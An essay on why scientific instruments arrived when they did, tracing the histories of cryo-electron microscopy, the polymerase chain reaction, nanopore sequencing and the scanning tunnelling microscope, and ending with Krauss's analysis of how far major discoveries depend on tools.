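In 1980 two researchers cooled tiny droplets of liquid water fast enough to make them glassy, which theory had suggested no practical method could do. The next year, Jacques Dubochet and Alasdair McDowall produced a film of glassy water on a microscope grid, and by 1984 Dubochet's group had striking pictures of viruses in such films.

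In 1990 Richard Henderson and his colleagues reached a resolution of 3.5 Å with bacteriorhodopsin, a membrane protein that forms flat crystals one molecule thick. The molecules were already lined up in the crystal, so the researchers didn't need software to align them. In 1995 Henderson calculated that about 10,000 separate particles should be enough to reach roughly 3 Å without a crystal, provided each weighed more than about 50 kilodaltons, or 50,000 times as much as a hydrogen atom.

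Real results fell far short of that. In 1997 two studies of the core of the hepatitis B virus reached 7.4 and 9 Å, the first single-particle structures finer than 10 Å. Other scientists called people in the field "blobologists". According to Subramaniam and colleagues, a protein's helices become visible at 7 Å, but most of its side chains, the chemical groups that give each part of the protein its properties, appear only at about 3 Å.

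The camera caused much of the remaining trouble. Electronic cameras converted electrons into light before recording an image, which added noise, so many microscopists still used film and scanned it one plate at a time. Direct electron detectors skip the conversion and can count individual electrons. Early versions appeared in the mid-2000s, and the detectors became widely available to buy in 2012 or 2013.

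The new detectors were also fast enough to record a film instead of a single exposure. When the beam hits the ice, the particles shift and blur the picture. Microscopists had known this since the early days, but *Progress towards an optimal specimen support for electron cryomicroscopy* notes that they could not measure the movement accurately until they had direct detectors. Software can align the film's frames before adding them together. This *motion correction* recovered detail that earlier microscopists had lost even with good specimens.

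In December 2013 Yifan Cheng, David Julius and their colleagues published a structure of TRPV1, the channel in nerve cells that responds to heat and to the substance that makes chillies hot. They built an atomic model of this fairly small membrane protein without crystallising it.

The Academy credits better electron sources, steadier cold stages and improved software as well as the detectors, and several groups had already reached high resolution with film. But those groups studied helices and viruses, which contain many identical units. A virus shell with 60 identical units provides 60 copies in each picture, and averaging them improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √60, or nearly eight. Most proteins have much less symmetry, so they needed the better detectors to reach high resolution.

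### After 2013

The Protein Data Bank is the public archive of molecular structures. The table shows how many it released each year. The cryo-EM figures come from RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*, and the crystallography figures come from the matching RCSB PDB table.

| Year | X-ray crystallography | Cryo-EM |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 8,141 | 67 |
| 2013 | 8,705 | 119 |
| 2016 | 9,921 | 412 |
| 2020 | 11,194 | 2,386 |
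| 2025 | 10,083 | 7,240 |

Releases of cryo-EM structures grew about 60-fold between 2013 and 2025, while releases of crystallography structures grew by 16%. In 2020 two groups used cryo-EM to reach atomic resolution, about 1.2 Å, with apoferritin, an unusually rigid and symmetrical protein. Researchers have since come close to that resolution with molecules less suited to the method, including a plant enzyme at 1.25 Å in 2025.

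Patwardhan and colleagues expected cryo-EM to match crystallography in early 2025, but it had not yet done so in the number of structures released. Klaholz now expects this at the end of 2026 or in 2027. Cryo-EM has already overtaken crystallography in new submissions, supplying 45.3% of them in 2025 (RCSB PDB, *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*) and 54.5% in the first quarter of 2026 (RCSB PDB, 2026). Releases lag behind submissions because most researchers ask the archive to hold a structure until they publish their paper.

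These totals overstate the number of separate discoveries. One set of images often yields several structures, and the archives hold about 300 entries for the respiratory complexes alone. The change in what biologists can study is better evidence that the instrument opened a field. Subramaniam and colleagues count more than ten times as many structures of complexes in cell membranes from cryo-EM as from crystallography. Crystallography still leads for small proteins, and those under 50 kilodaltons make up less than 2% of cryo-EM maps.

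### The last component

An instrument works only when its slowest component is ready. If the components become available in years *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the instrument first works in the latest of those years:

*I* = max(*c*₁, *c*₂, …)

For cryo-EM, rough dates are 1981 for the sorting software, 1984 for glassy ice and 2012 for the detectors, so *I* is 2012. If Frank had finished his software in half the time, biologists probably wouldn't have seen TRPV1 any sooner. An earlier detector would have helped, but one built in 1985 would not have saved the full 27 years, because the field would then have been waiting for more powerful computers. The Academy notes that in 1990 computers were still far too weak to align irregular particles well enough for high resolution.

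The components were less separate than the formula makes them look. Each improved gradually, and success with one gave people a reason to work on the others. Henderson, who had calculated what cryo-EM should be able to do, also helped develop the direct detectors.

The formula explains why progress can look like stagnation. Ice, software and microscopes all improved during the 1980s and 1990s, yet most of the pictures were still blobs, and many in the field doubted that they would ever get much sharper. Henderson's 1995 calculation was a better guide to what was possible than the pictures were, because it compared what microscopists were getting with what physics allowed. A large gap between the two means that some component is limiting the instrument, but the size of the gap can't be used to predict how long it will take someone to develop a better one.

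## Why was the polymerase chain reaction not invented earlier?

Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian biotechnology company Cetus, thought of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) in the spring of 1983 and got it to work that December. He needed no new apparatus. He later wrote that the reaction requires only a test tube, a few simple reagents and a source of heat. Other biochemists had published an outline of much the same procedure twelve years earlier, but nobody had turned it into a working method. The reason for the delay is less clear than it is for cryo-EM, which needed a detector that nobody could yet make.

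### How PCR copies DNA

A DNA molecule has two strands, each a chain of four kinds of chemical letter. A sits opposite T, and C opposite G, so either strand is enough to rebuild the other. Cells do this with an enzyme called DNA polymerase, which can only lengthen a piece of DNA that is already attached to the strand being copied. Chemists can therefore choose where copying begins by making a *primer*, a piece of DNA about 20 letters long that matches one place on the strand.

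PCR uses two primers, one for each strand, at opposite ends of the stretch of DNA to be copied. Heating the DNA to about 95°C separates its strands. When the mixture cools, the primers usually bind to their matching sites before the strands can rejoin, because the primers far outnumber the strands. The polymerase then extends each primer towards the other's binding site, which turns one copy of the stretch into two. Heating the mixture again starts the next cycle. According to *Single-Cell Isolation and Gene Analysis*, the first protocol had 20 to 27 cycles, each with two minutes at 95°C and two at 37°C.

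The new copies act as templates in the next cycle, so the number of copies grows exponentially. If the polymerase copies a fraction *E* of the strands in each cycle, one molecule becomes *N* molecules after *n* cycles:

*N* = (1 + *E*)ⁿ

With perfect copying, *E* is 1, and thirty cycles give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion copies. At 90% efficiency, each cycle multiplies the DNA by 1.9, and thirty cycles give about 230 million copies, roughly a fifth of the perfect yield. Three more cycles bring the total past 1.5 billion. With a single primer, the new strands have nowhere for the primer to attach, so only the original can act as a template, and thirty perfect cycles give only thirty copies.

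The second primer also makes PCR selective. According to Mullis (1993) in *The Polymerase Chain Reaction*, a single primer would stick to hundreds or thousands of places in human DNA. A stretch of DNA multiplies exponentially only where both primers bind fairly close together and face each other, which seldom happens by chance.

### When the ingredients became available

| Ingredient | First available | Easy to get |
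|---|---|---|
| DNA polymerase | 1957, in Arthur Kornberg's laboratory | By 1984 at the latest |
| Synthetic primers | 1960s, in Gobind Khorana's laboratory | Early 1980s |
| A known sequence to aim at | For natural DNA, mainly after Frederick Sanger's sequencing method of 1977 | Gradually after 1977 |
| Heat-stable polymerase | 1976, from a hot-spring bacterium | Late 1987 |

Biochemists had combined polymerase with short pieces of DNA by 1964. In *Enzymatic Synthesis of Deoxyribonucleic Acid, XVI* (1964), Kornberg, Bertsch, Khorana and colleagues studied how the enzyme copies such pieces.

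For most laboratories, though, primers stayed scarce for another fifteen years. The molecular biologist Bruce Wallace testified at a 1991 federal trial over the PCR patents that he could get synthetic DNA in about 1978 only because he worked with one of the chemists who knew how to make it. Making it took so much work that he listed the chemists as co-authors on his papers. By 1984 a laboratory could buy an expensive machine that made DNA automatically, or order what it needed from a supplier.

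PCR can work without a heat-stable enzyme. Polymerase from *E. coli* stops working at 95°C, so the researcher has to add a fresh dose in every cycle. Mullis and his colleagues ran PCR this tedious way for the first two years.

### What Kleppe and his colleagues wrote in 1971

Khorana's group was trying to build a gene from chemically made pieces and needed more copies of its DNA to analyse, according to Genetics Unzipped's *The story of PCR* (2020). The group used a primer and polymerase to copy single strands, a process it called repair replication. In 1971 Kjell Kleppe, a Norwegian researcher in the group, published a paper on this work with Khorana and others.

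At the end of the paper they proposed an extension. They would separate the two strands, let a primer attach to each, and add polymerase, which should produce two molecules of the original DNA. They could then repeat the cycle, adding fresh polymerase each time. They noted that the strands might rejoin before the primers could attach. If changing the amount of primer did not prevent this, they would have to keep the strands apart and copy them separately in every cycle.

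The paper therefore describes the two primers, the doubling and the repetition, but it includes no results from a two-primer experiment and no calculation of what repeated doubling would yield. It deals with short synthetic DNA, and picking out one gene from the three billion letters of the human genome is much harder.

Panet and Khorana outlined the process again in a 1974 paper and mentioned unpublished experiments, but it is unclear whether these used two primers. *PCR and Scientific Invention* (Mullis, 1994) lists, among other earlier work, a 1975 paper from another group on the "enzymatic multiplication" of a synthetic DNA fragment. Karen Bernstein, who covered the patent trial for the newsletter BioWorld, reported Cetus's argument that Khorana's laboratory had dropped the work by 1975 and that nobody heard of the process again until 1985.

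### From Mullis's idea to a working method

Mullis thought of PCR one Friday night while driving to his cabin. He was planning a way to read a single letter of a human gene, not trying to copy DNA. He decided to add a second primer as a check, partly because he had primers to spare. His laboratory made them for the rest of Cetus, and its new machine made them faster than his colleagues could use them.

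He then worried that loose DNA letters in the sample would spoil the result. He first thought of destroying them with another enzyme, but wrongly believed that he could not get rid of that enzyme afterwards by heating it. He instead considered using up the letters in a preliminary round of copying, and realised that this would double the DNA and that he could do it deliberately, again and again. He said that he might have missed PCR had he known that heating would work. This is his own account, given ten years later when he accepted the Nobel Prize, so he may have made some of the details neater in retelling it.

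Mullis spent the summer describing the idea to other scientists. He insisted that "there was not a single unknown in the scheme", but most of them looked for reasons it would fail. He remembered only one person being enthusiastic, Ron Cook, whose company made DNA-synthesis machines and would sell more if PCR worked.

The sceptics had a point, because PCR was harder to get working than it looked. In September 1983 Mullis put human DNA, primers and polymerase in a tube and left it at 37°C overnight, hoping that the strands would separate without heating and cooling. He saw no product. He succeeded on 16 December with a much easier target, a short piece of a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA). In June 1984 he showed results from a human gene on a poster at Cetus's annual meeting, but most of his colleagues ignored it. Joshua Lederberg, then a consultant to the company, did take an interest.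 Two years later he and Harriet Zuckerman wrote about discoveries that come later than they could have.

Cetus then put together a team that included Henry Erlich, Norman Arnheim and Randall Saiki. Staining did not reveal the copies the team made from human DNA, so in November 1984 they used Southern blotting, a technique from 1973 that picks out a particular DNA sequence with a labelled probe. The blots showed that the target sequence was multiplying. Saiki and his colleagues published the method in *Science* in December 1985, as part of a test for the sickle-cell mutation. *Nature* and *Science* both rejected Mullis's own paper on PCR, and it did not appear until 1987.

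*The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property* (Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan, 2006) examines whether Cetus delayed PCR by keeping it secret. Drawing partly on *Making PCR* (1996), the anthropologist Paul Rabinow's history of the work at Cetus, it concludes that most of the two-year delay came from the difficulty of getting the technique to work well.

The team also wanted a polymerase that could survive the heating, and chose the one from *Thermus aquaticus*, or *Taq*, a bacterium from the hot springs of Yellowstone. Mullis and an outside contractor both failed to make the enzyme, but in late 1985 David Gelfand and Susanne Stoffel purified it with three weeks of overtime. Users could now add the enzyme once and leave a machine to do the heating and cooling. The primers could also attach at a higher temperature, which made them stick to fewer wrong places. Cetus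 and its partner Perkin-Elmer began selling the enzyme and the machine in November 1987, and Saiki and his colleagues published their paper on *Taq* early in 1988.

### Missing ingredients, weak demand or a missing idea?

The chemical company DuPont sued Cetus in 1989, claiming that the Khorana group's papers invalidated the PCR patents. Wallace, testifying for DuPont, said that by early 1984 every step was standard practice and most laboratories probably had polymerase in the freezer. Cetus replied that, if so, somebody should have done it. Both claims can be true, and together they suggest that the obstacle was thinking of the method. Under cross-examination, Wallace agreed that PCR would probably have been useful in his own research in 1984 if he had thought of it. He had studied Khorana's work as a graduate student, but he wasn't sure he had read the Kleppe paper.

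The jury upheld both patents, but this does not prove that PCR was impossible before Mullis. Under the U.S. District Court's *Jury Instructions* (1991), DuPont could not invalidate the patents just by showing that the idea was obvious to try. It had to prove that someone with ordinary skill would have had good reason to expect success. The patent office had already found the earlier papers too "indefinite and uncertain" to support that expectation, and noted that none of them mentioned exponential copying.

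Missing ingredients can explain the wait from 1957 until some time in the 1960s, when Khorana's group learned to make suitable primers. Primers remained scarce in most other laboratories until about 1980. *Taq* polymerase explains none of the delay before 1983, because Mullis did without it and other researchers had described it seven years earlier, but it helps explain why PCR took four more years to become convenient.

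A lack of known sequences can account for about six years of the delay, from 1971 to 1977. Nobody could design primers for a gene without knowing at least the sequences at both ends, so most biologists had little use for PCR. But primers were also scarce in those years, so we can't add the two delays together. The lack of sequences also doesn't explain why Khorana's group stopped, because they knew the sequences of the DNA they had built and wanted copies of it.

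Khorana and his colleagues may have stopped because cloning offered another way to copy DNA. From 1973, biologists could insert a piece of DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. This worked even if nobody knew the sequence, and it was good enough for a researcher who wanted a large amount of one gene. But a researcher who wanted to compare the same gene in a hundred patients would have had to clone it a hundred times. Cloning could have reduced interest in PCR for as long as ten years, but it became a less convincing explanation as geneticists began to look for mutations. The jury never heard Khorana's own reasons, because neither side could obtain his testimony.

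An ordinary laboratory could get polymerase by about 1957, sequences by about 1977 and primers by about 1980. The last thing missing was someone who would pursue the idea, which took until about 1983, so PCR could have arrived about three years earlier. A laboratory as skilled as Khorana's might have made a simple version work in 1971, which would make the delay twelve years. But that version would have copied short synthetic DNA. The Cetus team's work on human genes depended on known sequences and Southern blotting, and the Khorana group had neither in 1971.

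### What researchers did with PCR

The Cetus team made discoveries with PCR before publishing the method. In the spring of 1985, about sixteen months after Mullis's first success, the team used it to find new variants of a gene involved in the immune system. In April 1986 Cetus scientists announced a PCR test for HIV in blood, and that September researchers elsewhere submitted a PCR study of mutations in a cancer gene. These results suggest that biologists already had questions they could use PCR to answer, though half of the PCR papers published in 1986 were about diagnostic tests, according to Fore and colleagues. In 1991 more than a thousand papers cited the original PCR publications.

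Later discoveries depended on being able to start with very little DNA. Russell Higuchi copied DNA from a single human hair in 1987, and he and others later recovered DNA from ancient remains. By 1989 Arnheim's laboratory was analysing individual sperm to see how often parental chromosomes had exchanged pieces. One man can supply thousands of sperm, enough to reveal exchanges too rare to find among the children of one family.

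## Why did nanopore sequencing take twenty-five years and the scanning tunnelling microscope about three?

Nanopore sequencing and the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) both measure changes in a very small electric current, the first as a strand of DNA passes through a hole and the second as a needle passes over an atom. The biophysicist David Deamer sketched the nanopore idea in 1989, and the first sequencers reached users in 2014. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, thought of the STM in late 1978 and had images of steps one atom high by the summer of 1981.

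### Sequencing before nanopores

Frederick Sanger's 1977 method uses polymerase to copy the DNA. The chemist mixes in a few altered letters that stop the copying wherever they attach, so the copies end at every possible position. The chemist then sorts the copies by length and reads the last letter of each to get the sequence. If copies of one, two and three letters end in G, A and T, the new strand begins GAT.

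Later machines read 500 to 600 letters at a time in this way. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so reading it six times takes about 33 million reads. Massively parallel machines, which large American centres were using by January 2008, fix millions of DNA fragments to a surface and read them together. In the most common design, the machine adds one coloured letter to each fragment, takes a photograph and repeats. Each read is only 75 to 150 letters long, but each photograph records the next letter of millions of reads.

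The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) puts the cost of the first draft of the human genome, finished in 2000, at about $300 million. By 2006, refinements to Sanger's method had cut the cost of a draft to about $14 million. With the new machines, it fell below $1,500 by late 2015, a more than 9,000-fold drop from 2006. In DataHub's copy of the institute's data, *Genome Sequencing Costs*, the cost falls from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $500 in May 2022, halving roughly every 14 months.

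NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that these figures exclude the cost of the research that produced the machines and of most of the analysis after sequencing. The figures from 2008 onward also depend on the laboratory having an existing human genome to use as a guide, and the first one was expensive to produce.

Cheap sequencing opened fields that PCR alone could not. An old bone holds DNA in short, damaged pieces, many of them from microbes that colonized it after death. Once biologists could afford to read all the pieces and discard the microbial ones, they could piece together whole ancient genomes, and a draft Neanderthal genome followed in 2010. Cheap sequencing also helped metagenomics grow. Biologists in this field read all the DNA in a sample of soil or gut contents, including DNA from microbes that nobody can grow in a dish.

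But short reads can't resolve long repeats. If the same 5,000 letters occur in two places, a 100-letter read from the middle could have come from either. A nanopore can read much longer pieces.

### How a nanopore reads DNA

A nanopore is a hole a few nanometres wide (a nanometre is 10 Å) in a membrane between two pools of salt water. A voltage drives ions through the hole, and an amplifier measures the current. DNA carries a negative charge, so the voltage also pulls a strand through the hole to the positive side. The strand blocks some of the ions, and because the four kinds of base differ in size, each should reduce the current by a different amount.

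Early measurements looked promising. *Use of a Single Nanometer-Scale Pore to Rapidly Examine Individual DNA or RNA Strands* reported a current of 120 picoamperes (pA, trillionths of an ampere) through an open pore. A strand made only of C reduced the current to 6 pA, and a strand made only of A reduced it to 18 pA.

The threefold difference in the RNA experiments was misleading, because the experimenters were not yet reading individual letters. *Three decades of nanopore sequencing* (Deamer, Akeson and Branton, 2016) explains that the difference came from the shapes of whole stretches of RNA. A run of C coils into a helix narrow enough to pass through the pore, while a run of A forms a wider helix that has to unwind first.

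### From a sketch to a signal

In June 1989 Deamer was driving through a forest in Oregon, thinking about how to get the building blocks of DNA into artificial cells. He knew of the Coulter counter, which counts blood cells by the dip in current as each one passes through a small hole. According to UC Santa Cruz's *From concept to commercialization* (2022), he realised that a much smaller hole might detect the letters of DNA in the same way, and pulled over to draw the idea.

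Much of the equipment already existed. Biophysicists had been measuring currents through single pores since the 1970s, according to *Nanopore Detector based analysis of single-molecule conformational kinetics and binding interactions*. Published work suggested that alpha-haemolysin, a toxin that bacteria use to make holes in cells, formed a pore wide enough for one strand of DNA. Yet Deamer waited two years to tell his colleague Daniel Branton about his idea, as he recalled in Lab News' *Rise of the nanopores for DNA sequencing*, and another two years had passed by 1993.

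Late that year he took some RNA to John Kasianowicz at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who was already working with the toxin. Brief dips in the current appeared as soon as they added the RNA. The same experiment might have failed four years earlier, in 1989, because the pore tended to close by itself and the closures could have hidden the signal. Kasianowicz and Sergey Bezrukov had only recently found conditions that stopped this. Researchers determined to do the experiment could perhaps have found those conditions sooner.

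Proving that the strands went all the way through took about three more years. The researchers put a mixture of single and double strands on one side of the membrane, then used PCR to count the molecules that reached the other side. Only single strands crossed, and their number matched the number of dips. *Nature* and *Science* both rejected the paper, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. Kasianowicz, Brandin and colleagues published it elsewhere in 1996 as *Characterization of individual polynucleotide molecules using a membrane channel*.

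The people involved disagree about how far-fetched the idea of nanopore sequencing was. Deamer and his co-authors called it "seemingly implausible", but Kasianowicz and Bezrukov (2016), in *On "Three decades of nanopore sequencing"*, objected that it was not implausible. *Deamer, Akeson & Branton reply* (2016) recalls that many grant reviewers had called it impossible. Such doubt may well have delayed the project. Deamer remembers one review in which two Nobel laureates were brought in to check whether any law of physics forbade it. They found none, and the grant went ahead.

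### Too fast and too blurred

The voltage pulled each letter of the strand through the pore in less than about 1 to 10 microseconds, but the amplifier needed more than 100 microseconds to distinguish it from the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio rises with the square root of the measuring time, the same rule that applies to averaging in cryo-EM, so measuring for a hundred times as long improves it tenfold. Lowering the voltage did not slow the strand enough.

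Church, Deamer and colleagues' 1998 patent, *Characterization of Individual Polymer Molecules Based on Monomer-Interface Interactions*, proposed using a polymerase, an enzyme that moves along DNA one letter at a time. A polymerase too large to enter the pore can sit at the opening and feed the strand through in steps, like a ratchet.

Finding an enzyme that could do this took about twelve years. By 2007 researchers had slowed strands greatly by binding enzymes to them, but the strands did not move in regular steps. Some polymerases did move in steps, but the voltage pulled them off, and nobody saw more than two steps in a row. In 2010 researchers tried the polymerase of phi29, a virus that infects bacteria. It stayed on the pore more than 10,000 times as long as an earlier enzyme, and they could soon follow 25 letters one by one.

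The pore was also too long. About twelve letters sit in the narrow part of alpha-haemolysin at once, and all of them affect the current. Twelve letters can form nearly 17 million (4¹²) sequences, far too many for each to have its own recognisable current. Researchers nevertheless identified single letters by holding a strand still in the pore. They distinguished one A among many Cs in 2005, and all four letters a few years later.

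In 1996 the structure of alpha-haemolysin revealed that the pore's narrow part was long, which remained an obstacle for more than a decade. Jens Gundlach at the University of Washington predicted that MspA, a pore from another bacterium, would work better because its narrowest part is only about 0.6 nm long. DNA could not pass through the natural version because its lining was negatively charged, so in 2008 his group replaced the charged parts with neutral or positive ones. By 2010 the altered pore could distinguish all four DNA letters. About five letters still affected the current at any moment, but five letters have only 1,024 (4⁵) possible sequences.

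The searches for the enzyme and the pore ran side by side and both succeeded in 2010, so finding only one sooner would probably have saved little time. More money might have shortened both searches. Deamer and colleagues say that progress sped up substantially after 2003, when NHGRI announced a programme that eventually offered over $50 million for cheaper ways to sequence DNA, including nanopores.

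In October 2011 Max Cherf took the enzyme from Santa Cruz to Gundlach's laboratory in Seattle. He and Elizabeth Manrao combined it with the MspA pore and soon saw a repeating pattern in the current as a strand with the repeated sequence CAT passed through. They presented the result at a conference in Florida in February 2012. A review published that year, *Stepping stones in DNA sequencing*, still listed the length of the pores and the speed of the strands among the problems to solve.

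### From one pore to a product

At the same conference, the British company Oxford Nanopore presented the MinION, a sequencer that weighs about 100 grams and plugs into a laptop. Earlier academic devices had used a single pore in a fragile film of fat. The MinION had 2,048 pores, from which software selected 512 to monitor, and the company had to invent a membrane strong enough to be shipped. It also had to find a new pore after a legal dispute with its competitor Illumina. The first users received their devices in June 2014.

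The early devices made many errors. The group at Santa Cruz found that only 66% of the letters in a read matched the known sequence in June 2014. By that November, new chemistry and software had raised the figure to 85%. Five laboratories later reported 92 to 93% when the device read both strands of each molecule. In 2022, UC Santa Cruz reported an accuracy close to 99%. If errors are random, a ten-letter stretch has about a 1.6% chance of being entirely correct at 66% accuracy and about a 90% chance at 99%.

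Many of the remaining errors came from the enzyme's uneven timing. The software missed a letter when the enzyme stepped too quickly, and could mistake one letter for several when the enzyme paused. Reading the same region many times removes some of these errors. One laboratory used MinION data alone to assemble a bacterial genome with 99.4% accuracy when single reads were still much less accurate.

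Scientists found uses for the device before it was very accurate. By early 2016 they had used it to track Ebola in Guinea and Liberia. *The Oxford Nanopore MinION* (Jain, Olsen and colleagues, 2016) reported reads of more than 150,000 letters, and according to *Why Are Long-Read Sequencing Methods Revolutionizing Microbiome Analysis?*, the longest exceeded 4 million by 2025. Long nanopore reads helped geneticists complete the first gap-free human genome in 2022.

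### How an STM detects atoms

An STM holds a sharp metal tip a few ångströms above a surface that conducts electricity. The two do not touch, so in everyday physics no current should flow at a low voltage. But an electron behaves partly like a wave that extends slightly beyond the metal, and some electrons cross the gap. Physicists call this *tunnelling*. The current *I* falls exponentially with the width of the gap, *s*:

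*I* = *I*₀ × e^(−1.025 × √φ × *s*)

Here *I*₀ is a constant for a given voltage, tip and surface, and *s* is in ångströms. The work function φ is the energy needed to pull an electron out of the metal, in electronvolts (eV). The number 1.025 comes from the electron's mass and Planck's constant.

For a typical φ of 4.5 eV, √φ is 2.12, so widening the gap by 1 Å multiplies the current by e^(−2.17), or about 0.114. The current falls nearly ninefold over less than the width of an atom. Binnig and Rohrer (1986), in *Scanning Tunneling Microscopy*, round this to a factor of ten.

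The microscope uses this sensitivity to follow the surface. As the tip moves sideways, a controller raises or lowers it to keep the current constant, and the record of its height becomes a map of the surface. A 10% rise in current means the tip is only about 0.04 Å too close. Piezoelectric ceramics, which stretch or shrink very slightly when the voltage across them changes, move the tip.

The tip doesn't have to be perfectly sharp. Any real tip is rough, and one atom usually sticks out furthest. According to Binnig and Rohrer, a second point set back by about two atoms carries a millionth as much current. Nearly all the current therefore passes through the foremost atom.

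### Zurich, 1978 to 1986

Rohrer had hired Binnig to study thin insulating layers, and they wanted to measure a patch less than 100 Å wide. They took a couple of weeks to realise that moving the probe across the surface would also produce an image. They submitted a patent disclosure in January 1979. Christoph Gerber, a skilled technician, and later Edi Weibel joined them.

The inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope spent a year building and testing an apparatus for very low temperatures and a very high vacuum, then never used it because it was too complicated. Its replacement had a glass vacuum vessel and a lot of Scotch tape. Building vibrations were the worst problem, so they floated the microscope above a superconducting lead bowl, which used about 20 litres of liquid helium an hour, and measured at night. On 16 March 1981 they measured a current that changed exponentially with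 distance, as expected for tunnelling.

But the slope implied a φ of barely 1 eV instead of about 5, as though the electrons were crossing an insulator rather than a vacuum. The researchers then found that their piezoelectric ceramics moved only half as far as the manufacturers said. If the true distance is half the assumed one, the current falls twice as steeply. The slope is proportional to √φ, so φ must be four times as large, or about 4 eV, which made the result convincing.

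Three months later, after spending part of that time waiting for power supplies, they had images of steps one atom high. Next they tried silicon, whose surface atoms rearrange themselves into a pattern that repeats at seven times the spacing of the crystal below. Surface scientists had proposed many models of this "7 × 7" pattern but could not agree on one. The microscope was working, but the first attempts failed because the team had not prepared the silicon properly. In the autumn of 1982 they took a colleague's advice not to bombard the surface with ions, and the pattern appeared at once. The images ruled out all the existing models, though one came very close.

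Binnig and Rohrer heard that some scientists were offering to bet cases of champagne that the images were computer simulations. No other group resolved atoms until early 1985, when several did within a few months. Binnig and Rohrer shared half of the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the other half went to Ernst Ruska for the electron microscope, as Physics Today's *Physics Nobel Prize awarded for microscopies old and new* reported.

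In the same year, Binnig, Gerber and Calvin Quate developed the atomic force microscope. It measures force instead of current between the tip and the surface, so it also works on insulators. By about 2000, scientists were publishing nearly 5,000 papers a year on microscopes that scan a surface with a probe.

### Should the clock start in 1966?

That year Russell Young, of the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), published a design for a microscope that would scan a metal tip over a surface and use a current to control the tip's height. His managers approved the project in 1969, and he began building with one technician in 1970. According to NIST's *The Topografiner*, management stopped the work in July 1971 to concentrate on calibration standards for microchip makers.

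By then Young's group had built the microscope, which he called the topografiner, and measured tunnelling through a vacuum with the height control switched off. With the control on, it worked only at a greater distance and a higher voltage. It could detect height differences of 3 nm but blurred details less than 400 nm apart, roughly the limit of an ordinary light microscope.

The control was unstable because the current rises exponentially as the tip approaches the surface. When the tip is 1 Å closer, the same tiny movement changes the current nine times as much, so a controller that responds correctly at one distance overreacts at the other and starts to shake the tip. An amplifier that takes the logarithm of the current solves this, because each ångström then changes its output by the same amount. Young had identified the problem and planned to fix it, and NIST suggests that this change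 alone might have allowed tunnelling images. NIST's account may be generous to Young, since he helped with it, but his 1972 paper already included a graph of the instability.

Better images might not have led him directly to imaging atoms, because nobody then expected a tip to resolve anything much smaller than its own radius, about 100 nm for the best tips.

Binnig and Rohrer learned of the topografiner about two years into their work, shortly before their first images, and did not build on it. Their own project should therefore be timed from 1978. But physicists already had good reason to build such a microscope in 1966, and the wait from then until the silicon images was sixteen years. Young's project lay idle for seven of those years, from 1971 to 1978. He stayed at the Bureau until 1981, the year of the breakthrough in Zurich.

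By 1978, the idea of vacuum tunnelling was about twenty years old. Another researcher had tried it with a movable tip by 1976, and a 1978 thesis contained current curves similar to those Binnig and Rohrer later measured. The parts for a scanning tunnelling microscope were probably good enough by then, but the physicists working on tunnelling had not combined them into one. In this respect, the microscope's early history looks more like that of PCR than that of cryo-EM.

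### Where the difference came from

The difference is smaller when both instruments are timed to the same milestone. The usual comparison counts three years to the STM's first images, but twenty-five to the nanopore sequencer's arrival in laboratories outside the developers' own.

| Milestone | STM | Years from idea | Nanopore | Years from idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Late 1978 | 0 | June 1989 | 0 |
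| First clear signal | March 1981 | About 2.5 | Late 1993 | About 4.5 |
| Atoms resolved, or letters read in order | Autumn 1982 | About 4 | October 2011 | About 22 |
| In use more widely | Early 1985 | About 6.5 | June 2014 | 25 |

Most of the difference came after the first signal. From that point, the STM took a year and a half to produce images of atoms, while the nanopore took eighteen years to produce a sequence.

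The physics of tunnelling explains part of the difference. The STM needed a probe as fine as an atom, and a rough piece of metal provided one because nearly all the current went through its foremost atom. The nanopore needed to sense one letter at a time, but every letter in the narrow part of the pore affected the current. Its developers had to replace the pore and find an enzyme. Binnig and Rohrer had difficult problems with vibration, positioning and tips, but they could tackle them with materials that were already available.

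The STM team in Zurich could probably run trials faster too. Binnig and Rohrer could change a tip by touching it gently to the surface or raising the voltage, then look at the next image. To test a new version of a pore, a biochemist has to alter a gene, grow bacteria, purify the protein and insert it into a membrane, which usually takes a week or more. But even one trial a fortnight would have allowed about 300 between 1998 and 2010, so slow trials were only part of the problem. Researchers also didn't know which proteins to try. The STM team had a slow trial as well, losing a full year to an apparatus they abandoned.

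Team size doesn't explain the difference. Four people developed the STM, while several university groups and eventually a company worked on nanopore sequencing, but the extra people probably joined because the problem was hard and had a large market.

Proteins are harder to adapt than metal parts, which a machinist can shorten. A biochemist has to find a protein of roughly the right shape and then alter it without spoiling it. But this probably does not explain the whole delay. Artificial pores were not an easy alternative, and in 2016 Deamer and colleagues still treated holes in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, as a possibility to test. Cryo-EM also took decades, and its last missing component was an electronic detector, not a protein.

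These two cases cannot show how much each cause mattered, because the STM had a stronger signal, faster trials and fewer missing components, and it needed no proteins. Both projects also succeeded, and comparing only successes makes development look faster than it usually is, because it leaves out the instruments that nobody finished.

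## How often do major discoveries follow a new instrument?

People remember the telescope and PCR because of what researchers discovered with them, so famous cases can't show how common the pattern is. Freeman Dyson counted twenty tool-driven revolutions but named only two, so his count doesn't settle the question either. Lists of discoveries compiled by other people are better evidence. Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has analysed a very broad list and concludes that new tools set off practically every major discovery. His data show that modern discoveries depend heavily on tools of some kind, but they are much weaker evidence that a lack of those tools had held the discoveries back.

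### What Krauss counted

In *Redefining the scientific method*, Krauss (2024) compiled 761 discoveries. Of these, 533 won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022. The other 228 come from seven books that each list the top 100 scientists or discoveries across all fields and periods. Krauss used the main publication on each discovery, which for a laureate is the prize-winning paper, to record whether the scientists had made observations, run an experiment, tested a hypothesis, or used what he calls a sophisticated method or instrument.

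About 94% of the discoveries involved observation, 81% involved testing a hypothesis and 75% involved an experiment. Only 71% involved all three, although textbooks often present them together as "the scientific method". All the Nobel discoveries used a sophisticated method or instrument, and Krauss concludes that scientists today cannot make discoveries without one.

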